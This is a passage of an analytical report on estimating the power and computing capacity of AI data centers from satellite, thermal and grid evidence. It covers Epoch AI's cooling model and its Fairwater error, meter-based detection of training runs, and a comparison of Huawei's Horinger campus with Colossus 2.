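Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the errors it has found so far are all within that range. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it compared them with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

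These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the range of 77 to 118 percent partly reflects how well the model fits data used to tune it. Epoch acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A better test would be to publish estimates for new sites and compare them with figures released later.

The choice of sites may also make the model seem more accurate than it is. Epoch can check an estimate only where someone has released a permit, a chip count or a power figure, and such sites are mostly in open countries. The model may be less accurate for Chinese sites if their cooling equipment has a different capacity from similar-looking products in Epoch's specifications.

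The factor of 1.4 allows for some of this by covering estimates from 71 to 140 percent of the true value, but one estimate in five still falls outside that range.

Errors at individual sites matter less to a government interested in a rival's total power, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If 25 sites of equal size had independent errors of the kind Epoch expects, the estimate of their combined power would usually be within about 10 percent of the true figure. But errors shared by all the sites would not cancel. If Epoch had the wrong cooling overhead for a country's standard design, its estimates would be off by the same proportion at every site.

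### Microsoft's Fairwater, misread by a factor of three or more

At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch assumed the large fans outside belonged to evaporative cooling towers. On that assumption, the model estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW, which Epoch considered unrealistic for its size. Epoch later learned that the equipment was air-cooled.

Microsoft's description of the equipment makes the mistake easy to understand. *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) says that pipes carry the hot water to cooling "fins" on each side of the data center, where 172 fans cool it before it returns. Each fan is 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, slightly larger than those on Google's cooling towers. Lockwood identifies the equipment as closed-loop dry coolers.

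A rough calculation gives almost the same wrong answer. At Omaha, 210.5 MW spread over 28 fans is 7.5 MW per fan. A 20-foot fan has 1.23 times the area, so a cooling tower with fans of that size might remove 9.2 MW for each one, and 172 of them would remove about 1.6 GW. (If Omaha's 210.5 MW had come from only 14 fans, the answer would be 3.2 GW, which is another reason to think that the figure covers both buildings.)

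Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is 443 MW of facility power. The first result was therefore between three and four times too high, depending on whether it was meant to measure IT power or facility power. Epoch no longer lists the cooling model among its sources for the site and instead relies on satellite images, company statements, regulatory filings, and the availability and efficiency of chips.

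Some of the overestimate may appear in Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), which said that each building would consume around a gigawatt, more than twice the current figure for the first one. But it warned that its estimates for Fairwater were somewhat more speculative than those for other sites.

Epoch's current estimate may be too high as well. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* cites county filings that list 194.4 MW of data halls in one building and 43.2 MW in another. These add up to 237.6 MW, but the article gives 337.6 MW for the whole data center, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Epoch's estimate is 9 percent above the higher total and 55 percent above the lower one.

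#### Floor area as a check

Epoch noticed its mistake because of the building's size, and some researchers use size to estimate power directly. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found that power capacity is highly correlated with floor area. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on sites of known capacity, then used it to estimate capacity at the other sites from floor area, climate and other features.

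Floor area is a crude guide to an AI data center's power, because some rooms hold much more powerful equipment than others. According to the county filings, Fairwater's larger building has about 356 watts of data hall capacity per square foot, and the smaller one has 147. An analyst who used the smaller building's figure for the larger one would underestimate its power by more than half.

Still, 1.5 GW in the larger building would be about 2,750 watts per square foot, nearly eight times the density the filings indicate. Comparing power with floor area can reveal an error that large, though it can't distinguish 300 MW from 400 MW.

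Low-angle images can prevent this sort of mistake, and Epoch sometimes uses drone footage to identify the exact type of cooling equipment. It had drone images of a sister site near Atlanta, and it did use the cooling model there. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 321 MW of IT power for the site's first two buildings.

### Buildings with no visible fans

Amazon's standard building has no obvious outdoor fans for the cooling model to count. Epoch says the building's cooling system is harder to analyze from above and is currently outside the model's scope. Analysts therefore need permits, company statements, chip counts or electrical equipment to estimate its power. In a country that publishes no permits, they might be able to measure only a substation and a roof.

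Operators could also choose designs that hide the cooling equipment without meaning to deceive anyone. In its guide to AI data centers, Epoch mentions that an operator can release hot water into a river. This can harm aquatic wildlife, and the Clean Water Act regulates it in the United States. A government that cared less about the river could cool a large site with few or no fans, which would make the cooling model a poor guide to the site's power.

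### Heim and Pilz's doubts, two years later

Heim and Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could show much about a site's power consumption or its chips. Estimates of the chips still depend on evidence other than satellite images.

Power capacity has been easier to estimate than skeptics expected, at least for sites with familiar equipment. The cooling model came within 1 percent of the permit at Omaha, if the figure covers both buildings, and the six estimates at Abilene differed by less than a factor of 1.4. Such estimates can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, and can often show when a site's capacity has doubled.

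But Epoch had more than satellite images for all these sites. It had a permit at Omaha, Crusoe's figures at Abilene, and a utility's disclosures at Colossus 1. At Fairwater, where it misidentified the equipment, the model was off by a factor of at least three. Heim and Pilz's objection is therefore still strong for a site that analysts can study only from above. If they have no documents, the factor of two that the specifications allow is a safer margin than 1.4, though even that is too narrow if they are unsure of the type of cooling.

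They were also strictly right about consumption, since the model estimates only capacity. An ordinary photograph of Omaha's cooling towers would produce the same 210.5 MW estimate whether Google was running all the chips in the buildings or only half of them.

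## Telling whether a site is running, and on what

A building can be finished before it is in use. In March 2026, Epoch AI described Buildings 5 to 8 at Stargate Abilene as structurally complete, with their roofs on and a substation that looked finished, but it could not yet confirm that they were operating. It estimated the campus's IT power at 421 MW, about what four buildings would use at 103 MW each. Counting all eight would have roughly doubled the estimate.

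Analysts look for moving fans, heat and disturbances in the power grid to tell whether a data center is running. Measurements of its electricity use could also help distinguish training from inference, which is harder, but so far only for someone with access to the site.

### Fans, vapor and parked cars

Spinning cooling fans are the clearest visible sign that a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* notes "colored motion artifacts" on many of the fans in a satellite image of Meta's data center at Eagle Mountain, Utah, along with cars at the building entrances. Epoch treats this as strong evidence that Buildings 1 and 2 are operating.

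The colors appear because most imaging satellites record red, green and blue light with separate lines of detectors. As the satellite moves, each line passes over the same spot a fraction of a second after the one before, and software later overlays the three images. The colors of a roof combine normally because it stays in the same place, but an airplane in flight moves between images and often shows up as a short row of colored airplanes.

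A running fan can look tinted in a satellite image if the satellite records different colors at slightly different times. Suppose a 5.5-meter fan turns twice a second and the satellite records red light a twentieth of a second after blue. In that time each blade turns 36 degrees, and its tip moves 1.7 meters. A patch that was pale blade in the blue image may be dark opening in the red one, so it looks tinted when the two are combined. If the fan is still, the patch is the same in both images and looks gray. The effect is harder to see on small fans, because commercial satellites usually record color about four times more coarsely than black and white. An image sold as 30-centimeter may have color pixels 1.2 meters wide, which is wider than a typical fan on an air-cooled chiller.

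The colors show that a fan is turning but not how fast. The blades look alike, so a fan looks as if it hasn't moved when each blade has turned exactly to the position of the next. Even a known speed would give only a rough idea of the load, because the same fan removes more heat in cold weather than in hot weather. The 133 MW of IT power that Epoch lists for Eagle Mountain is therefore an estimate of capacity.

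Fans can also turn in a building with no working computers. Contractors often test a new cooling system with electric heaters in place of the servers, so an empty hall can look like a working one for a few days. Wind can also turn an idle fan, although it is unlikely to turn many at once. A still fan is weak evidence that a building is off, since operators run fewer fans on cold days or at low load.

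Cooling towers give off a white plume when their warm, wet exhaust meets cold air and the vapor condenses. A plume is good evidence that a tower is removing heat, but on a hot, dry afternoon, when the towers are working hardest, there may be no visible plume. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers don't evaporate water, so they never produce one.

Cars are weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists says vehicles alone are not a significant indicator of activity because they show only that staff are probably on site. A building where contractors are still installing racks may well have more cars outside than one that is running.

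It is easier to be sure a site is off when it lacks something it needs to operate. In June 2026, the Stargate data center in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, had no completed roofs and no signs of active cooling, and Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* put its IT power at zero.

Each image also shows only one moment. If a building's fans are still in one usable image and spinning in the next, it could have opened at any time between the two. Without documents, analysts can't date an opening more precisely than that, whether at Huawei's Horinger campus or elsewhere.

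### Heat from orbit

Warmer surfaces give off more infrared radiation, so analysts can convert a thermal satellite's measurements into temperatures. The US Geological Survey's standard product, described in *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Temperature*, gives them in kelvins. To estimate a data center's power from these temperatures, analysts would also need to know how much of its heat warms the surfaces the satellite can observe.

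Suppose a site uses 100 MW and covers 10 hectares, or 100,000 square meters. It gives off 1,000 watts for every square meter, about as much as full sunlight delivers to the ground. That sounds easy to detect. But if the site had to radiate all of it, its surfaces would have to be at about 127 degrees Celsius. (A surface at absolute temperature T radiates at most σT<sup>4</sup> watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. At 300 kelvins, or 27 degrees Celsius, this comes to 459 watts. Radiating another 1,000 watts requires about 400 kelvins.)

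Real roofs and chillers are much cooler than that because most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. Satellites measure ground temperature at wavelengths where clear air is almost transparent, so they barely detect the warm air rising from a chiller. Evaporative cooling is even harder to detect, because a cooling tower that removes 100 MW by evaporating about 40 liters of water every second may have surfaces cooler than the asphalt next to it. Satellites mostly detect the remaining heat, such as that from the roof, the transformers and the warm metal around the fans.

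Sunlight is another problem because at midday it can add as much heat per square meter as the computers do, and it warms dark roofs more than pale ones. Night images avoid most of this. SatVu's HotSat-2 crosses the equator northward at noon, according to the World Meteorological Organization's record *HOTSAT-2*, so it crosses southward at around midnight, when its images should be more useful for detecting the computers' heat.

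Analysts can already make numerical estimates from a site's heat if the source is hot enough. A poster by HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality team, describes VIIRS Nightfire, a dataset whose operators monitor more than 20,000 sites every night. They use infrared images to calculate the temperature and radiant heat of each source and, for gas flares, how much gas is burning. A flare is far hotter than its surroundings and radiates strongly, but the outside of a data center is usually within a few tens of degrees of the surrounding air, so a similar calculation would be much more sensitive to sun, wind and the type of cooling.

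#### Coarse images from Landsat and MODIS

In the same poster, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined Landsat 8 thermal images of the QTS Atlanta 1 data center from January to June 2022 and found that the site was visibly warmer than the infrastructure around it. They call the work exploratory and do not estimate the site's load. A Landsat thermal pixel covers a hectare, so even a 10-hectare site would fill only about ten pixels. A large roof heated by the sun could also look warmer than its surroundings, even with no computers under it.

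A much larger study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), used even coarser images. It compared land temperatures from 2004 to 2024, measured by NASA's MODIS instruments and mapped on a 500-meter grid, with the opening dates of data centers. To limit the influence of other activities, it used only the 8,472 sites in its database outside dense urban areas. It found that the land was 2.07 degrees Celsius warmer on average after a data center opened, with increases at individual sites of between 0.3 and 9.1 degrees.

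The timing supports their explanation, because builders clear the land well before a data center opens. The size of the effect is harder to believe. Marinoni and colleagues report an average increase of 1 degree as far as 4.5 km from a data center. A circle of that radius covers 64 square kilometers, and each square meter of ground radiates about 5.4 more watts when it is a degree warmer. Roughly calculated, supplying that extra radiation would take almost 350 MW, not counting any heat the wind carries away, and most data centers use far less than that.

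Other development around the data centers, with roofs and asphalt replacing vegetation, probably explains much of the warming. The study also doesn't relate the temperature increase to each site's power use, so it offers no way to estimate load.

#### SatVu's sharper images

SatVu's thermal images have 3.5-meter pixels, about 800 of which fit inside one Landsat thermal pixel, so an analyst can compare one row of chillers with another. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which it called a data center. The company said that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the facility were active and which were dormant.

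A month later, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offered investors a way to learn when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. Each scene covers 16 square kilometers, enough for almost any campus. SatVu also promised round-the-clock monitoring, "regardless of weather".

These are a seller's claims, and some are too strong. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, so the weather does matter. The December announcement referred to "near-real-time activity", but SatVu had no working satellite at the time. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* says that the company's first satellite operated only from June to December 2023. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* concludes that the image was most likely from 2023, which would make it about two years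 old.

The image may still be a fair example of what the sensor can do. A transformer under load should be warmer than an idle one beside it, and neighboring equipment of the same type gets much the same sun and wind. Comparing units within a single image is therefore more reliable than converting their temperatures into megawatts. SatVu gave no load figure for Rockdale.

SatVu's newer satellites make more frequent images possible. The first images from HotSat-2 showed refineries in Cuba and India and a gas plant in Australia. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite imaged the Cuban refinery on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. A government would want similarly early evidence about a rival's data center, but refineries contain much hotter equipment than data centers do. In December, SatNews'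 *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from a third satellite.

There appears to be no public, independent test that compares heat measured from orbit with a data center's metered power. Such a test would need night images of one site at several known loads, in similar weather, to show whether measured heat rises with load. Texas bitcoin mines might be good places to try it, because they often cut their power use when electricity is expensive. Until someone does this, thermal images are better evidence of which buildings are running than of how heavily their chips are being used.

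Even to confirm that the first two units at Abilene were operating, SynMax flew drones with thermal cameras. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* says that the flights provide insights that satellite images and public filings cannot. This is partly an advertisement for the drones, but SynMax also sells satellite analysis, so it had some reason not to criticize satellites.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

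To train a large model, thousands of chips each process a different share of the same batch of data. They must combine their results before any can start on the next batch. Their power use is high while they compute and drops while they exchange results and wait for the slowest chip. Since they all do this together, the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this pattern mathematically. In their model, a training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by an average of 30 percent for the remainder. They based these numbers on published studies of chips and servers because there were no public measurements from the newest data centers.

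The swings can be large. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100 chips, which would use about 16 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW per 10,000 chips. A 30 percent drop would be almost 5 MW, and it would repeat about once a second for weeks. Longer pauses, for example to save a copy of the model, can cause bigger drops. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that a site's power can fall within seconds from nearly full to close to its idle level of 20 to 25 percent.

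Inference has no such steady rhythm. Requests arrive at random times, and some take much longer to answer than others. A server works on many requests at once and adds or removes some at every step, so its power use is irregular. There is also nothing to make the power use of separate servers rise and fall together.

If 10,000 servers in a data center all swing by 1 kilowatt at the same moment, the site's power swings by 10,000 kilowatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel, and the typical fluctuation is only about 100 kilowatts, because it grows with the square root of the number of servers.

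Training and inference also differ over longer periods. According to Mughees and colleagues, a training run draws power steadily from hour to hour, like an industrial load, while the power used for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. An hourly record of a site's power use might therefore give some indication of whether it is running training or inference. But a service with customers around the world would have a flatter pattern, and an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work.

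### Detecting the rhythm at the facility's meter

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggested that power draw might distinguish developing AI from deploying it. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker, has since helped test the idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which asked whether a meter on a data center's main power supply could reveal a large training run at a site supposed to be doing inference.

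They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power use of one, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and building their own for inference. One job accounted for 90 percent of the computers' peak power, and the rest went to smaller training jobs and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data). The test was to tell whether the main job was training or inference.

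An overheating chip or a congested network can slow a training run for seconds or hours, so a method that looks for one fixed frequency may lose track of it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a technique used to follow drifting signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second in each piece. It then looks for the strongest path of frequencies from piece to piece, with a penalty for sudden jumps. Training produces a continuous line that the path can follow, while inference produces scattered noise.

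When the operator made no attempt to hide the run, the program detected training in 96 percent of the five-minute samples if the rhythm varied very widely, and detected every run if it varied less. It gave false alarms in 1 percent of the samples without training. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23 percent of moderately unsteady ones.

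The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second, and each should average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a whole second largely cancels out the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, and in the simulations this cut detection to 32 percent. An ordinary electricity meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be no use.

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site with no training run would still set off about three alarms a day, because there are 288 five-minute samples in a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also developed a test that combines the evidence from successive samples, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent for a whole run. They found that hiding a training run from the meter is possible but costly.

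The main weakness is the simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they chose the size of the inference fluctuations themselves and have not checked it against a real site. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, there will be more false alarms. They acknowledge that some legitimate work also has a regular rhythm, such as running a model through a large set of test questions or processing users' prompts on servers that do nothing else. They also found that the power controls on a single Nvidia A100 chip caused a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, which is within the range the program searches.

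A positive result would show that something at the site is running in a steady cycle. That would be a good reason to look closer, but it would not prove that the activity is training or measure the size of the run. If an agreement allowed fine-tuning or small training runs, the program would detect those too, and inspectors would need other evidence to tell whether a run had exceeded the limit.

Stronger evidence comes from real hardware, but collecting it requires even closer access. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around a chip's supply cables inside the server. Using millions of readings a second, they distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy.

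A facility meter is less intrusive, but it still has to go on the site's electricity supply, and the verifier must be able to protect it from tampering. A rival cannot install one from abroad, so the method is not a form of national technical means, though it could be useful under an agreement that provides for metering.

### What a rival could measure from farther away

All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, so when a load changes anywhere, they all speed up or slow down very slightly. In principle, this changes the frequency at every socket on the grid. But a 5 MW swing is only one part in 100,000 of the load on a 500 GW grid, and millions of other loads are switching on and off at the same time. The voltage also changes, but this effect fades with distance from the data center.

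Resonance can make a power swing much easier to detect. Groups of generators in different regions naturally sway against one another, often less than once a second. A load that rises and falls at the same rate can build up a large oscillation through repeated small pushes. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) reports that large training runs can cause swings of tens of megawatts, 0.05 to 1 times a second. In the paper's simulations of three test grids, some of these swings grew into dangerous oscillations.

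They study this as a danger to the grid, but a rival might hope to get information from it. That would be difficult because the size of an oscillation doesn't depend only on the load that causes it. Krajacic and colleagues show that it also depends on where the data center connects, how quickly the grid damps oscillations, and how close the training rhythm is to one of the grid's natural frequencies. A modest training run at a sensitive location could therefore cause more disturbance than a big one elsewhere. Two data centers can also reinforce or partly cancel each other's effects.

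Engineers have methods for tracing an oscillation to its source. Grid operators can use them well because they have synchronized instruments at many points and know how the network is connected. A foreign observer with loggers plugged into a few sockets has neither advantage. An intelligence agency that obtained the grid operator's measurements would be in a much better position, but it would be relying more on espionage than on remote sensing.

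Mughees and colleagues describe a 2025 investigation in Northern Virginia, in which the utility Dominion Energy traced a months-long oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second to one data center campus among several served by the same substations. There is no evidence that training caused the oscillation. It was about ten times faster than the rhythm Kimpson and colleagues look for, and the control systems in a data center's power equipment can also cause oscillations in this range.

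Accidents can also reveal how much load is running. In July 2024, data centers switched to backup power after a transmission line fault in the same area, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. After a similar fault in July 2026, more than 3 GW disconnected. Anyone logging the grid's frequency, even far away, should be able to notice a loss that large. A rival could conclude that at least that much data center load had been running just before, which a photograph cannot show. But the 2024 event involved around 60 connection points, and the rival could not tell from the total which sites were running AI.

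#### Home sensors and distorted power

In the largest experiment with distant electrical measurements, Bloomberg compared readings from about a million home sensors, run by the company Whisker Labs, with a map of data centers. The electricity supply in the United States is a smooth wave that repeats 60 times a second. Electronic equipment that draws current unevenly adds faster waves, called harmonics, which distort the main wave. Data Center Dynamics reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings were within 50 miles of large data center activity.

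That finding is disputed, and it is only a correlation. Data centers tend to be near cities, which also have many solar panels and electric vehicles, and both can cause harmonics. A stronger test would be to measure the same homes before and after a nearby data center opened, or to check whether the distortion changed with the data center's load.

Even if data centers cause the distortion, it would be little help in finding or monitoring one. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers almost 7,900 square miles. In the average county, 1.7 percent of the sensors had at least one monthly reading above the threshold for bad harmonics. In Loudoun County, Virginia, with its exceptional concentration of data centers, the share was more than four times as high, or upwards of 7 percent. If it was about 7 or 8 percent, more than nine in ten sensors there never crossed the threshold, so a few sensors could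 easily miss a site.

Harmonics come from the equipment that converts power for the computers, so there is no obvious reason why they would differ between training and inference. The analysis also relied on a million sensors that Americans had installed in their homes. A foreign government might be able to buy such data about the United States, but the United States is unlikely to be able to buy equivalent data about China.

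### Batteries and on-site power

A battery between the chips and the grid can hide the training rhythm by supplying extra power while the chips compute and recharging while they exchange results, so the site's demand looks flat. Kimpson and colleagues point out that this wouldn't slow the training. The owner would have to pay for the equipment, replace it as it wore out, and accept losing some energy in every cycle.

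A flat load is not evidence that the owner is hiding something, because an owner may want to smooth the load anyway to avoid disturbing the grid. Colossus 1 already has batteries that can deliver about 120 MW. A 30 percent drop in its estimated 340 MW of IT power would be 102 MW, so in principle the batteries could absorb the swings.

Milder smoothing weakens the signal without removing it. In the simulations, equipment that removed half of the swing near the training rhythm lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90 percent or more could cut the rate roughly in half. Those results are for a meter at the site. Someone measuring from farther away starts with a much fainter signal and could lose it with less smoothing.

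Mughees and colleagues say that uninterruptible power supplies, which keep the computers running during an outage, can also reduce the fluctuations that reach the grid. But Krajacic and colleagues describe an "Eco mode" in which the computers bypass this equipment and draw power straight from the grid. The same training run might therefore look different from outside if the operator switched this mode on or off.

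An inspector could detect training despite a battery by moving the meter between the battery and the chips, or by putting a second meter on the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter has to go there too. A rival monitoring from outside the site can't install these meters.

On-site generation can remove all electrical evidence. While a site runs only on its own turbines, as Colossus 2 did in May 2026, its training runs cannot disturb the grid. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases its timeline for the site on satellite and drone images, the cooling model and company statements, with no electrical measurements. However, the turbines' exhaust stacks are much hotter than a chiller and should be easier to detect in thermal images.

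## Converting power into computing capacity: Huawei's Horinger campus

Images don't show which chips a site has, so analysts must infer the chips' type and number before converting IT power into computing capacity. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is a useful test because Epoch AI has published an estimate for each building and Chinese officials publish computing totals for the surrounding area.

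### From megawatts to chips

Epoch divides a site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for the chip alone, and the two overheads account for the power used by the rest of the server and the network equipment. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined overhead of 1.74, which comes from Nvidia's GB200 servers and may not suit Huawei's.

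The analyst then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's performance relative to an H100. An Nvidia B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a Huawei Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and Nvidia chips rated at 1,200 watts. With overheads, each chip needs about 2,090 watts, so the site can run 47,800 chips, or roughly 119,000 H100-equivalents. If it instead has Huawei chips that need 1,500 watts each, it can run 66,700, which is 40 percent more chips but only 51,000 H100-equivalents.

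### Inferring the chips from the owner and the date

Epoch usually infers which chips a site has from estimates of how many chips of each type the owner has acquired over time. It normally assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia B200s.

Huawei owns the Horinger campus and designs its own AI chips, so the chips there are probably Huawei's. To determine which models were installed, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and use. They concluded that the first building has mostly 910C chips with some older 910Bs, and that the later buildings have only 910Cs. They estimated that the campus was running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

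Sales also limit how many chips Huawei's customers can have in total. Cottier and Bye put sales of the 910C at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11 percent of them. The estimate for Horinger would be hard to believe if it required half of all the 910Cs sold.

The opening date is less helpful when a company is switching from one chip to another. According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip production, the Ascend 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. A building that opened in August could therefore contain some of these newer chips, and nothing on the roof would show it.

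### Horinger, building by building

Huawei's campus has three zones, all with nearly identical three-story buildings. Land clearing began in all three on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. An image from August 2026 shows one building in the North zone with three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another with no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that a zone with so little cooling probably has no powerful AI chips, so they left it out of their estimate, whereas an estimate based on floor area would have included it.

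| Building | Running by | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 | Image: moving fans |
| 4 (South) | May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 | Image: moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 (South) | August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 | Image: moving fans |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW | 23,000 | Image and local government announcement |
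| 6 (South) | February 2028 (expected) | 135 MW | 37,000 | Image of construction and reported plans |

The first three buildings add up to 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Building 5 accounts for almost half of that, and the evidence that it is running comes from a single image.

Images show when the buildings were finished, what cooling equipment they have and whether the fans are turning. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment to estimate 286 MW of IT power for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5. Epoch AI's entry for the campus gives 216 MW for the same buildings because it multiplies their capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger New Area.

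That percentage is an average for a whole development zone, where banks and telecom companies own data centers as well as Huawei, and a new AI building may be more or less full than a bank's. The estimate would rise to 107,000 H100-equivalents if all the racks in the three running buildings were in use, and fall to 64,000 if only 60 percent were.

A local government announcement also affected the expected opening date of Building 2. An image from June 7, 2026, showed the building structurally complete, and there was little construction activity by August 18. The government then announced a "completion acceptance filing" dated around September 23. Epoch treated that as the completion date and allowed three more months to install the servers, which gave an opening date of December 22. Counting three months from the August image would have put the opening in November.

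Epoch's estimate of Building 6's computing capacity relies even more on reports. In August, the images showed only that the building was under construction. The estimate starts from a report that it can hold 100,000 AI chips and will use the Ascend 950. Epoch assumes that 76 percent of that capacity will be in use.

Building 6 is expected to supply about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 in Buildings 4 and 5. The difference arises because the Ascend 950 has only about half the performance of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, which makes it slower than the 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei made the processor dies smaller because large ones are harder to make without defects. An analyst who assumed that newer chips are always more efficient would overestimate the building's computing capacity.

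### Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2

Epoch AI's August 2026 entry for Colossus 2 in Memphis gives 946 MW of IT power and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has 18 percent of the power:

170 ÷ 946 = 0.18

But it has only 7 percent of the computing capacity:

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 = 0.07

Each megawatt at Colossus 2 therefore supplies about 2.5 times as much computing capacity as one at Horinger. An analyst who applied the Colossus 2 rate to Horinger would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

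SemiAnalysis had found a similar difference between the two companies' hardware more than a year earlier. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's GB200 system performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's 910C system.

The estimate for Colossus 2 is much more secure, because SpaceX gave the number of chips in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW, a second of 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW, and an expansion with at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW. Epoch interpreted these megawatts as server power and multiplied the total by its IT overhead of 1.14:

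(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW

Epoch then used satellite images to check whether the expansion had happened. The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both are within about 10 percent of the figure from the filing. At Horinger, Epoch had to work in the other direction, estimating the number of chips from the cooling equipment, and it had no count from the owner to check the estimate against.

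Colossus 2 may have grown since August, although Cottier and Bye were still using that month's figure in November. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) puts the whole company's capacity at 1.7 GW on September 30, while Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 add up to about 1.3 GW of IT power. SpaceX may define capacity differently. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has announced two more Colossus 2 sites in Southaven, Mississippi, due by the end of the year. If they open on time, Horinger's share will fall further even with Building 2 running.

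H100-equivalents are also based on chips' rated performance. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. For training, Horinger's usable capacity may therefore be less than 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

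### How far off the estimate could be

A counting error makes little difference. Suppose Horinger's three running buildings had 50 identical cooling units and an analyst missed one. The estimate would fall by 2 percent, or about 1,600 H100-equivalents. Other mistakes matter much more:

| If this were true | Horinger would have |
|---|---|
| Epoch's assumptions are right | 81,000 H100-equivalents |
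| The analyst missed 1 of 50 cooling units | 79,000 |
| The power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 or 113,000 |
| Building 5 has Ascend 950s | 64,000 |
| All the chips are like those at Colossus 2 | 200,000 |

Mistaking one type of cooling for another could cause an even larger error, but at Fairwater the mistake produced an estimate that was implausible for the building's size. Comparing the estimate with the building's size would not reveal a wrong guess about the chips.

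Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Much of that uncertainty comes from error in the cooling model. If the model's errors are lognormally distributed, an estimate that is within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases is within a factor of about 1.54 in 90 percent. That alone would give a range of 53,000 to 125,000. The rest presumably comes from uncertainty about the chips and how full the racks are.

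The interval runs from 3 to 13 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2, so it is safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller, as long as it has Huawei chips. The 200,000 in the table lies well outside the interval. The assumption that Horinger has Huawei chips is a good one, because Huawei owns the campus and Huawei documents describe its servers.

### VNET's campus at Ulanqab

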